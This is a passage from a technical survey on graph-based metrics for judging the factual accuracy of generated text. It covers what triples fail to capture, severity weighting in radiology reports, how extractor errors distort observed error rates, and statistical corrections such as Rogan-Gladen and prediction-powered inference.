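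Word overlap reproduces that score. Three of the five words in "Former England seamer James Tremlett" also appear in the source's description of Chris, which gives 0.6. The action and its object match perfectly, so the average is (0.6 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.87. According to the paper, human raters often reduce a score drastically for a single mistake, which it calls "strike-out scoring", whereas metrics tend to give credit for everything that matches.

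### What a triple leaves out

If a true text and a false one produce the same graph, no graph score can tell them apart. This can happen whenever the difference between them doesn't fit into a subject, relation and object. The table gives six examples:

| What the triple loses | Sentence | Plain triples | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The French Academy of Sciences never elected Marie Curie. | (French Academy of Sciences, elected, Marie Curie) | Qualifier or semantic role |
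| Hedging | Radiation may have caused Curie's final illness. | (radiation, caused, Curie's final illness) | Qualifier |
| Date of validity | Donald Trump was president of the US in 2018. | (Donald Trump, president of, US) | Qualifier or semantic role |
| Quantity | The scan shows a 3 cm mass in the left lung. | (mass, located in, left lung) | Qualifier |
| Condition | Take a second tablet only if the pain returns. | (patient, takes, second tablet) | Linked event nodes |
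| More than two participants | Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. | (Curie, won, physics prize), (Curie, won, chemistry prize), (Curie, won a prize in, 1903), (Curie, won a prize in, 1911) | Event nodes |

A text that swapped the years of Curie's two prizes would produce the same four triples as the correct sentence, so it would get a perfect score on both edit distance and triple F1.

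*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) gives the Trump triple as an example of this limitation in its own system, which checks LLM answers one triple at a time. The triple was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

Triples can also lose the source of a claim. *AnnIE* (2021) describes a tool for building extraction benchmarks, and its guidelines use the sentence "Conspiracy theorists say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya." Annotators list two triples as acceptable extractions, one that includes the attribution and one that states only that Obama was born in Kenya. An extractor could therefore pass the benchmark while turning a report of a false belief into a false statement.

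The simplest remedy is to put the missing information in the relation, as GraphEval does with quantities. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the triple (Ibuprofen, may cause, GI bleeding), which keeps the hedge. But soft matching could then score "may cause" and "causes" as nearly the same.

#### Qualifiers

A qualifier is extra information attached to a triple, such as a date or a marker of negation. *OPIEC* (2019) presents a collection of triples from Wikipedia with annotations for negation, certainty, attribution, quantities, time and place. *A Survey on Open Information Extraction* (2018) gives an example from an extractor called MinIE, which produces the triple (Superman, was born on, beautiful Krypton) with annotations recording that the claim is negated and that it is Pinocchio's belief. A program that compared only the triples would miss the negation and reverse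 the claim's meaning.

*MIST* (2022) proposes giving each extracted fact a factuality rating, so that programs don't treat speculation as fact. It also suggests special relations for abilities and obligations. For example, "X can influence Y" would become (X, hasCapabilityTo_influence, Y).

However, the evaluator then needs a rule for comparing qualifiers. Suppose the reference dates the Curies' marriage to 1895. If all qualifiers must match, a text that mentions the marriage without a date counts as wrong, but if the program ignores qualifiers, a text that gives the wrong year counts as correct. Comparing only the qualifiers that both graphs contain avoids both problems, but it also lets a text drop the word "not" without penalty.

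#### Event nodes

Event nodes, such as the one for the Curie marriage earlier, keep the details of an event together. Each of Curie's two prizes would have its own event node, linked to Curie, the prize and the year. If a text swapped the years, four of the six edges would still match, giving a triple F1 of 0.67 instead of 1. Edges between events can also express conditions, such as taking a tablet only if pain returns.

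*Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (2021) presents MONTEE, an extractor that distinguishes between events that happened, events that didn't, and events that are uncertain.

Event nodes make the comparison harder because they have no names. The program has to match events in the text to events in the reference, so it loses the main advantage of uniquely named entities. Omissions also increase the edit distance more, since leaving out the chemistry prize takes six edits to repair instead of two.

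#### Semantic-role tuples

SRLScore replaces triples with lists of seven roles: agent, negation, relation, patient (the person or thing acted on), recipient, time and location. For example, a sentence about Mueller giving Mary a book becomes (Mueller, None, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin). "None" marks an empty role, here negation.

The program compares each tuple from the summary with every tuple from the source and keeps the highest score. With equal weights, the score for a pair of tuples is the average similarity over the roles that the summary tuple fills. The program then averages these highest scores.

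Ignoring roles that the summary leaves empty prevents the score from falling when a summary omits a date, but it also hides a missing "not". Suppose the source says that a drug did not cure a patient, and the summary says that it did. The summary fills three roles (agent, relation and patient), and all three match, so it gets a perfect score. If the summary instead adds a "not" that isn't in the source, it fills four roles, three of which match, and scores 0.75. An evaluator could correct this by comparing the negation role even when it is empty.

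On the QAGS-C news summaries, using seven roles instead of three raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.62 to 0.67. It rose from 0.13 to 0.20 on QAGS-X and from 0.41 to 0.43 on SummEval. The improvements were statistically significant mainly on SummEval, the largest of the three sets.

SRLScore's tuples have no separate roles for hedges, quantities or conditions. SRLScore took 2.35 seconds per QAGS-C summary, about ten times as long as BARTScore, a metric based on the probabilities a language model assigns to words. Resolving pronouns and other references to the same entity raised the time to 19.32 seconds.

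Some differences in meaning may not fit any of these formats. For example, Wei and colleagues say that adding or removing nodes and edges may not capture changes in tone, intent and implied meaning.

### Different errors with the same total

*A Spectral Theory of Distortion in LLM Graph Reconstruction* (Shen, 2026) examines how a single distance can hide the kind of error a model made. Shen gave three small language models about three-quarters of the edges in each of 45 artificial graphs and asked for the complete list. The models could invent edges, omit edges or do both.

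Shen measured the difference between the original and reconstructed graphs with a spectral distance. This compares the eigenvalues of the graphs' Laplacians, which are matrices that record how the nodes are connected. For a graph with *n* nodes, if the model adds *a* edges and loses *d*, the distance satisfies:

(2/*n*)|*a* − *d*| ≤ distance ≤ (2/*n*)(*a* + *d*)

If the model only adds edges or only loses them, the two limits are equal, and the distance is the number of changed edges multiplied by 2/*n*. Inventing 20 edges therefore gives the same distance as losing 20.

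When a model both invents and loses edges, the distance can be very low. In one graph with 28 nodes, Llama 3.1 8B invented 19 edges and lost 19 others. The number of edges stayed the same, and the distance was only 0.16, with an upper limit of 2.71.

Shen proves that a distance above the lower limit means the model both added and lost edges. If the distance exceeds the limit by *X*, the model added at least *nX*/4 edges and lost at least *nX*/4. For the 28-node graph, this guarantees only two additions and two losses, but the model made 19 of each. The test also missed half of the 58 reconstructions in which a model both added and lost edges.

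These results apply to undirected graphs with the same nodes, compared by spectral distance. Edge-only edit distance would count all 38 changes in the Llama example, but it still wouldn't show how many were additions.

For edge-only edit distance, the evaluator can recover the split from the sizes of the two graphs. If the distance is *D*, the generated graph has *g* triples and the reference has *h*, then:

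- extra triples = (*D* + *g* − *h*)/2
- missing triples = (*D* − *g* + *h*)/2.

In the Llama example, *g* and *h* are equal, so the formulas give 38/2, or 19, of each. They can't tell whether an extra triple contradicts a missing one or has nothing to do with it. This table shows four texts with an edge-only distance of 4 from a reference with ten facts:

| Text | Contradictions | Additions | Omissions | Triple F1 |
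|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets two facts wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Omits two facts and invents two unrelated ones | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Omits four facts | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Invents four facts | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.83 |

Triple F1 gives its highest score to the text with four false statements and its lowest to the text with none.

### Severity

When all edits have equal costs, a trivial mistake also counts as much as a dangerous one. Radiology provides the clearest evidence, because a wrong detail in a report can change a patient's treatment.

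*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested RadGraph F1, the graph-based score for chest X-ray reports, and eight other scores on 400 pairs of reports. An LLM created each pair by rewriting a report to introduce either a clinically significant error or a harmless difference, and clinicians checked the result. Changing the size of a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm counted as significant, but changing the distance between the tip of a breathing tube and a landmark in the airway from 1 cm to 0.9 cm did not.

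RadGraph F1 averaged 81 out of 100 for the significant errors and 59 for the harmless differences, so the harmless differences lowered the score more. It averaged 92 for significant errors in size or distance and 89 for significant errors involving negation, such as reporting a collapsed lung that the original ruled out.

The design of the test explains part of this gap. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the pairs with significant errors but often removed it from the harmless pairs. The unchanged text raised the scores for the significant errors. But real reports also contain a lot of correct text, which can keep the score high despite one serious mistake.

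An evaluator can give each fact a weight. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, worked with heart and lung radiologists to define four levels:

| Finding | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax (a life-threatening collapsed lung) | 1 |
| Not urgent, but affects treatment | 0.5 |
| Worth recording, but with little clinical effect | 0.25 |
| Expected or harmless | 0 |

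Their score adds up the credit for correct findings, subtracts the weight of false ones and divides the result by the total weight of the reference findings. Suppose a scan shows a tension pneumothorax, with a weight of 1, and a small lump that needs follow-up, with a weight of 0.5. A report that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, and one that mentions only the lump scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If each finding counts equally, both reports have an F1 of 0.67.

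Baharoon and colleagues compared their method with error counts from six radiologists on 50 cases, each with four candidate reports. Without severity weights, their automatic error count had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with the radiologists' count of significant errors, depending on the set of reports. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.80 with weights, and 0.41 to 0.64 for RadGraph F1. The gain from weighting was consistent but small compared with the uncertainty in a sample of 50.

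Setting the weights takes expert judgement, and they can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta is normal in a 75-year-old but may need attention in a 25-year-old. Experts also disagree. Li and colleagues found that the average correlation between pairs of radiologists' counts of significant errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 across types of error and report.

Another option is to learn the weights from human ratings. *Weisfeiler-Leman in the BAMBOO* proposes this for graphs of sentence meaning, since an edge that marks negation should usually matter more than one that adds a description. For example, "The pretty warbler sings" and "The bird sings gently" have similar meanings, while "The bird doesn't sing" means something quite different.

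### Reporting each kind of error separately

An evaluator should report contradictions, unsupported additions and omissions as separate counts, along with the number of triples in each graph. A reader can then decide which errors matter for the task.

RefChecker labels each triple as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the reference, and reports the share with each label. When two annotators labelled the same triples for the RefChecker benchmark, they agreed 95% of the time. In that benchmark, an average of 25% of triples were contradicted when models answered from memory, compared with 6% when they had an accurate source.

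For users who want a single number, Hu and colleagues suggest scoring supported triples as 1, unverifiable ones as 0 and contradicted ones as −1. But a text with five supported and five contradicted triples would average 0, as would a text with ten unverifiable triples. RefChecker also leaves out omissions, which would need a separate count.

Medical evaluations often separate errors in similar ways. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* records inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately for 100 hospital visits. The results suggest that different kinds of error tend to appear in different parts of a summary, which could help a doctor decide where to look. On average, individual errors had low potential for harm.

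*RadMatch* (2026) describes a metric that counts the clinically significant errors in each radiology report and gives the total number of errors separately. The metric divides significant errors into those that affect findings in the reference and those that come from the generated report. In MedRAGChecker, Ji and colleagues report a separate error rate for claims about drugs, diseases and side effects, so that harmless mistakes don't hide dangerous ones.

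A developer who compares many models may still need one score to rank them. If the developer publishes the error counts first, other people can apply different weights without repeating the evaluation. In the CRIMSON experiment, the plain error count also agreed with the radiologists more closely than the combined score did, partly because the radiologists were counting errors too.

Counts alone can make one mistake look like many. In the text about Lise Meitner, a single wrong name would be counted as five additions and five omissions. Edit distance with relabelling identifies that name, so the relabelling would be useful alongside the counts as a suggested correction, even though the distance of 1/22 is a misleading measure of accuracy.

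## How extraction errors enter the score

An extractor can turn a true sentence into a false triple. If a text says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and the extractor records (Warsaw, born in, Marie Curie), the triple won't match the reference, and the evaluator will count an error that the text doesn't contain. An extractor can also omit a false statement or correct it, which hides a real error.

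### The observed error rate

Let *h* be the share of a text's stated facts that are false, and *p* the share of extracted triples that are faithful to the text. The other triples, which misrepresent the text, are spurious. Assume that spurious triples never match the reference, that the extractor handles true and false statements equally well, and that the reference contains every relevant fact.

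A share *ph* of the triples then faithfully records false statements, and a share 1 − *p* is spurious. None of these triples match the reference, so the observed error rate is:

*ph* + (1 − *p*)

Suppose a text states 100 facts, of which 5 are false. The extractor captures 80 of the 100 faithfully, including 4 of the false ones, and adds about 9 spurious triples, so its precision *p* is 0.9. About 13 of the 89 triples fail to match, only 4 of them because the text is wrong. The observed error rate is therefore 0.145 instead of the true 0.05.

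The 20 statements that the extractor missed don't affect this rate, because it missed the same proportion of true and false ones. They do lower the count of false statements, because one of the five is missing from the graph.

The formula is equivalent to 1 − *p*(1 − *h*), so the observed precision is the true precision multiplied by *p*. An incomplete reference lowers precision in the same way. If the reference covers 75% of the true statements, the observed precision is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.64, and a text with 5% false statements appears to have 36%.

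Extraction errors can also reverse a ranking:

| System | False facts (*h*) | Faithful triples (*p*) | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.155 |

System B makes fewer errors, but its observed error rate is more than 50% higher. It would rank first only if at least 94% of its triples were faithful.

Extraction quality varies between texts. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) asked two LLMs to extract statistical results from research papers in five fields. When GPT-5.2 read one paper at a time, its average F1 was 0.43 for civil engineering and 0.19 for social science.

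In two of their tasks, 21.6% of the spurious records had a real pair of variables but the wrong method, effect size or condition. A matching rule that compared only the variables would accept these records. If a fifth of all spurious triples matched the reference by accident, the observed rate in the first example would be 0.125 instead of 0.145.

Extraction errors are especially likely to make totals wrong. When Tan and D'Souza had the models count the papers with a sample size above 100, only 20% of the answers were right, although F1 for extracting the underlying data was 0.66. An exact count of factual errors has the same weakness, because one missed or invented triple is enough to change it.

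### The floor score

The floor score is the distance that a fully correct text receives because the extractor makes mistakes. Suppose a text states exactly the 45 facts in the reference, and the extractor has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. The extractor produces 40 triples, of which 36 are correct. Turning this graph into the reference takes 4 edge deletions and 9 insertions, and the maximum cost is 40 + 45 = 85, so the normalised distance is 13/85, or 0.153.

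Extraction errors alone give a flawless text a distance of 1 minus the extractor's F1, by the same algebra that links edge-only distance to triple F1. An evaluator who rejected every text with a distance above 0.1 would therefore routinely reject flawless texts.

Now suppose that a share *h* of the facts is wrong and each wrong fact replaces a correct one. The number of shared triples falls by the same proportion. If *F* is the extractor's F1, the distance becomes:

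1 − *F*(1 − *h*)

With *F* at 0.847 and *h* at 0.05, the distance is 0.195, whereas a perfect extractor would give 0.05. Subtracting the floor of 0.153 leaves 0.042, which is slightly too low because the extractor misses some of the errors. Dividing 0.042 by *F* recovers 0.05.

### Evidence from sentence graphs

Opitz and Frank (2020), in *Towards a Decomposable Metric for Explainable Evaluation of Text Generation from AMR*, measured something close to a floor score. They studied systems that generate sentences from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs, which represent the meaning of a sentence. They used an extractor, called a parser in this field, to convert each generated sentence back into a graph, then compared that graph with the original using a soft version of Smatch.

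They also scored the human-written sentences from which annotators had made the original graphs. These are the F1 scores out of 100 with three parsers:

| Parser | Human-written sentences | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTSA | 73.7 | 70.5 | 66.9 |
| GPLA | 76.2 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| GSII | 81.5 | 75.3 | 71.5 |

With GSII, the best system scored 24.7 points below perfect, and the human-written sentences scored 18.5 points below. Most of the system's apparent error would therefore remain even if it wrote like a person. Human annotators also draw different graphs for the same sentence, with agreement between 71 and 83 on a similar scale, so parser mistakes don't explain all of this error.

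Changing the parser moved every score by several points but barely changed the ranking of the systems. The same system came first with all three parsers, and the rankings from GPLA and GSII had a correlation of 0.95. This is reassuring for comparing systems, although Opitz and Frank did not check whether the rankings agreed with human judgement.

Manning and Schneider (2021), in *Referenceless Parsing-Based Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation*, compared the graph score with human ratings of how well sentences from five systems expressed the meaning of the input graphs. The score's correlation with the ratings rose with the quality of the parser, from 0.36 to 0.46 to 0.49. The highest was still below the 0.52 for BLEU, which only counts shared words.

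Manning then corrected the best parser's graphs by hand for 406 sentences, leaving out those that human raters had found incomprehensible. The correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Raters gave one sentence about the Institute for Science and International Security full marks, but the parser failed to recognise the institute's name, and the sentence scored 0.22. With a corrected graph, it scored 0.88. Manning sometimes consulted the original graph to keep the format consistent, so the corrected graphs may have had a small advantage.

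The parser's mistakes also affected some systems more than others. Three of the five systems wrote only in lower case, which made names harder to recognise. In one sentence, the parser read "us", meaning the United States, as "we". Correcting the graphs raised the correlation by 0.14 to 0.24 for these three systems and by 0.05 to 0.12 for the two that used capitals. Capitalisation had therefore affected measured accuracy, much as in the example of systems A and B.

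### Extracting both graphs from text

In closed-domain checking, the same extractor often builds both graphs, so some of its mistakes cancel out. For example, if it swaps the subject and object of "born in" in both graphs, the two triples still match.

Omissions shared by both graphs are more dangerous because they can hide factual errors. Suppose the source dates the Curies' wedding to 1895 and the generated text dates it to 1896. An extractor that leaves out dates will produce (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie) from both, and the text will get a perfect score.

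If the extractor instead omits different facts from each text, some correct statements have no match in the source graph. For the earlier text, *h* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.9. If the extractor finds each relevant source fact 80% of the time, regardless of what it found in the generated text, the observed error rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.316, far above the true rate of 0.05. If it finds every relevant source fact and produces the same spurious triples from both texts, the observed rate is 0.045, slightly below the true rate. Noël and colleagues found that, in legal documents, missed entities lowered the scores of correct answers.

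Opitz and Frank tested two-sided extraction by replacing each human-made graph with the parser's graph of the original sentence. The systems' scores rose by only 0.4 points on average, and one pair of systems swapped places in the ranking. If the parser had made the same mistakes in both sentences, the scores should have risen much more. The two sentences were worded differently, so some mistakes probably cancelled while others created new mismatches. A summary that copies whole sentences from its source should benefit more from cancellation than one that paraphrases.

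### Variation between runs

Extracting a graph from the same text twice can produce different results. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that extracted claims three times from the same written chain of reasoning. The average Jaccard overlap, the number of claims two runs share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.89 in the test with Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 in the test with DeepSeek V3.2.

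A Jaccard overlap of *J* corresponds to a normalised edge-only distance of (1 − *J*)/(1 + *J*). If the claims were triples, comparing a text with itself would give distances of about 0.06 and 0.12. Summary measures of the graphs' structure were comparatively stable, so a graph's individual claims can change while its overall structure stays much the same.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't stop extraction results from varying between runs. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) reports that two runs on the same document at a temperature of 0.2 found 94 and 91 entities, and two at 0 found 83 and 86. The paper suggests that the service running the model introduces some of this variation, which later steps amplify. Two runs per setting are too few to show whether the lower temperature reduced the variation.

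In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), an extractor processed one interview ten times at various temperatures and captured one limitation in only seven of the runs. If each of two graphs independently had a 0.7 probability of including such a fact, exactly one of them would include it 42% of the time. The evaluator would then count an addition or an omission, although both texts stated the fact. The extractor also added connections that the interview implied but didn't state.

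Extraction seems to be more consistent on shorter inputs. In *ATOM* (2025), repeated extractions with GPT-4.1 overlapped much more on short statements of single facts than on whole paragraphs. But splitting a paragraph into such statements takes another model call, which can introduce more variation.

An evaluator can also average the scores from several extractor runs, which reduces random variation but not the average error. With *h* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.9, the average of a thousand runs would still be about 0.145.

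### Prompts that see both texts

Besides keeping names consistent, the joint prompt that Haskins and Adams use tells the model to represent similar triples the same way in both graphs after extraction. If two different entities refer to "a similar event or concept", the model must give them the same label. The prompt also tells the model to skip less important details.

A model following these instructions could hide a real error. If a source says that a company agreed to buy a rival and the summary says that it bought the rival, the model might give both events the same relation because they are similar.

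The model adjusts the article's reference graph to fit each summary, so two summaries of the same article may be scored against different graphs.

Haskins and Adams don't compare joint extraction with separate extraction in their experiments, so the size of this effect is unknown. In one of their published explanations, the model keeps a fairly small difference between a claim linking the game Space Invaders to 1970 and a source that places its development in the late 1970s. Harmonisation can also be incomplete. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the first graph has the relation "premiered in" and the second has "premiered" for the same event.

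Longer prompts may make extraction less accurate too. When Tan and D'Souza put all the papers from one field in a single prompt, average F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2. Each prompt held about ten papers, so combining one article with its summary should have a smaller effect.

A safer design is to extract the graphs separately and match the names afterwards. The evaluator can then inspect every pair of names that the program treated as equal.

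### Silent corrections

An LLM extracting a triple from "Marie Curie was born in Paris" may replace Paris with Warsaw, her actual birthplace, because of what it learned in training. The triple misrepresents the text but matches the reference, so the error isn't counted. This violates two of the three assumptions behind the error formula: that spurious triples don't match the reference, and that the extractor treats true and false statements alike.

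To calculate the effect, we can group the triples by whether they came from true or false statements. In the earlier example, 5% of the triples come from false statements, and none of these match. Another 9.5% come from true statements that the extractor misread, so the observed rate is 14.5%. If the extractor silently corrects 40% of the false statements, only 3% of the triples are mismatches from false statements, and the observed rate falls to 12.5%.

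The evidence that extractors favor stored knowledge over the text is indirect. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models asked to reason from a premise that contradicts their training often fall back on the stored fact, though they sometimes rely too heavily on the premise. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) describes earlier research in which larger models often relied on stored knowledge over conflicting text, depending on how coherent and reliable the text seemed.

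These experiments involve reasoning, which is probably harder than copying a stated fact into a triple, so they don't show how often an extractor would correct a wrong birthplace. Such corrections, if they happen, should be most common for famous subjects, where the extractor is most likely to have learned the right answer. They could also favour some systems over others. An extractor may have learned the same falsehoods as the model that wrote a text, especially if they are the same model, and leave those errors in place while correcting another model's.

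In closed-domain checking, an extractor can also make a correct summary appear to contradict its source. For example, if a news article reports a new prime minister and the summary repeats this, an extractor with outdated knowledge might put the previous prime minister in the summary's graph.

### Known-correct texts and planted errors

The simplest way to measure the floor is to score texts known to be correct. In the basketball experiment by Wiseman and colleagues, about 92% of the records extracted from human-written reports were in the table. If those reports contained no errors, *p* was about 0.92. The best neural system's 71% would then imply a true precision of 0.71/0.92, or about 77%.

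For edge-only distance, the evaluator can measure the floor *D*₀ and convert a text's distance *D* into an estimated error rate:

*h* = (*D* − *D*₀)/(1 − *D*₀)

With a floor of 0.153 and a distance of 0.195, this gives 0.05. The calculation assumes that the extractor is as accurate on the generated text as on the known-correct text. A floor measured on sentences with capitals would have been wrong for the lower-case systems that Manning and Schneider studied. The known-correct texts should therefore match the generated ones in subject, length, density of facts and formatting.

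An evaluator can find silent corrections by planting errors in a correct text, for example by replacing Warsaw with Paris. The extracted triple may then contain Paris, Warsaw or neither. If it contains Warsaw, the extractor has silently corrected the error. A floor score can't reveal these corrections because it is measured on correct text, which has no errors to correct.

The evaluator can repeat the test with an invented person, for whom the extractor has no stored birthplace. If planted errors survive extraction more often in the invented biography than in Curie's, stored knowledge is a likely cause of the difference. To test a joint prompt in the same way, the evaluator can change one fact in a copy of the source, give the model both versions and check whether the graphs still differ.

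Planted errors, such as the company names that Noël and colleagues swapped, may not resemble the ones that models make. A high detection rate therefore applies only to the kinds of error that the evaluator planted.

### Correcting the rate with an audit

An evaluator can estimate *p* directly by having a person compare a random sample of triples with the text. If *e* is the observed error rate, rearranging the first formula gives:

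*h* = 1 − (1 − *e*)/*p*

With *e* at 0.145 and *p* at 0.9, *h* is 0.05. But a small mistake in *p* causes a large relative mistake in *h*:

| Estimated *p* | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | −0.006 |
| 0.88 | 0.028 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 |
| 0.92 | 0.071 |

An audit of 400 triples would give a 95% interval for *p* of about 0.87 to 0.93. Even if the evaluator knew *e* exactly, the corrected error rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.08. Estimating the corrected rate to within 0.01 would take about 3,850 triples, and more if mistakes cluster in particular texts.

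Auditing only the mismatches takes less work, because the auditor has to decide only which mismatches come from real errors. In the example, 31% do. But this audit misses silent corrections, because they look like matches.

A sample of triples can't show what the extractor missed, so the auditor also has to read some of the texts in full. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction from Text Without Supervision*, by Lermanda, Ojeda and Reutter, proposes a score that could help the auditor choose which texts to read. A program turns each triple into a sentence and uses embeddings to compare it with the sentences in the source. The score reflects how much of the source the graph covers, and it correlated strongly with scores based on human-made graphs. Like other embedding-based scores, it may overlook wrong names.

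The correction above is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let *d* be the share of false statements that the program flags, and *f* the share of true statements that it flags by mistake. Then:

*h* = (*e* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

The simpler version assumes that *d* is 1 and *f* is 1 − *p*. If the extractor silently corrects 40% of false statements, *d* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.125. An evaluator who still assumed that *d* was 1 would estimate the true error rate as 0.028 instead of the correct 0.05.

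*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to LLMs that judge whether answers are correct. In a simulation, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones, the 95% intervals from the corrected scores contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw scores almost never did.

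The corrected intervals can be wide. When Lee and colleagues estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, the average interval width ranged from 0.18 to 0.27. Intervals that wide would be too imprecise to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%.

They also compare the correction with using the human labels alone. By their formula, if a judge is right about 90% of both correct and incorrect answers, the correction is more precise than a direct human estimate only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. For a text generator that gets 5% of its facts wrong, checking a random sample of facts by hand and ignoring the graph score would give a more precise estimate. The comparison assumes that both kinds of label cost the same, but comparing a triple with a sentence is often quicker than finding out whether the sentence is true.

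### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines many automatic scores with a few human labels, but it doesn't require the evaluator to estimate *d* and *f*. Suppose the program flags 14.5% of all the statements in a collection. In a random sample, it flags 15%, while people find that 5.5% are false. The program's rate is 9.5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the evaluator subtracts 9.5 from 14.5 and estimates that 5% of the statements in the collection are false.

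In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare PPI with the Rogan-Gladen formula and prove that PPI has lower variance in large samples. They also examine PPI++, which gives the automatic scores less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

The next table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, from their variance formulas for a text collection in which 5% of statements are false. It assumes that people check 400 statements and that the program scores a very large number and flags every false statement.

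| Method | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| PPI | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 | 0.6 |

How much statistical correction helps depends on the extractor's accuracy. With the weaker extractor, the Rogan-Gladen formula and plain PPI give less precise estimates than the human labels alone, and PPI++ gives only slightly more precise ones. With the better extractor, all three corrections give more precise estimates than the human labels alone.

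To use these methods, the evaluator has to match the extracted triples to statements in the text. This isn't always possible, because a spurious triple may have no matching statement and the program produces no triple for a statement it misses. One solution is to compare scores for whole texts instead. A person records the share of false facts in each sampled text, and the evaluator works out the average difference between the graph scores and these shares, then subtracts it from the average graph score. This works with PPI because the scores can be any numbers, including normalised edit distances.

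PPI assumes that the hand-checked texts are a random sample of the collection. Suppose the evaluator instead reuses labels from an older collection in which 20% of statements were false. With *p* at 0.9, the program overstated the error rate in that collection by an average of only 8 points, so the estimate for the new collection would be 6.5% instead of 5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it avoids this problem if the extractor makes mistakes at the same rates in both collections.

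### Using one correction for several systems

A single estimate of the extractor's accuracy can be inaccurate for individual systems. The table shows the results for systems A and B if the evaluator uses their average *p*, 0.915, for both.

| System | True error rate | Observed | Corrected with average *p* | Corrected with own *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.155 | 0.077 | 0.04 |

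The shared correction keeps the wrong order and makes the gap slightly larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect when LLM judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared Rogan-Gladen correction widened that to 33 points, with a 95% interval entirely below zero.

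Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly ranked Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as its accuracy on correct answers plus its accuracy on incorrect ones, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In the graph-based model, the equivalent quantity is *d* − *f*, which equals *p* when the program flags every false statement.

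Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model, along with the difference and its uncertainty. A shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.
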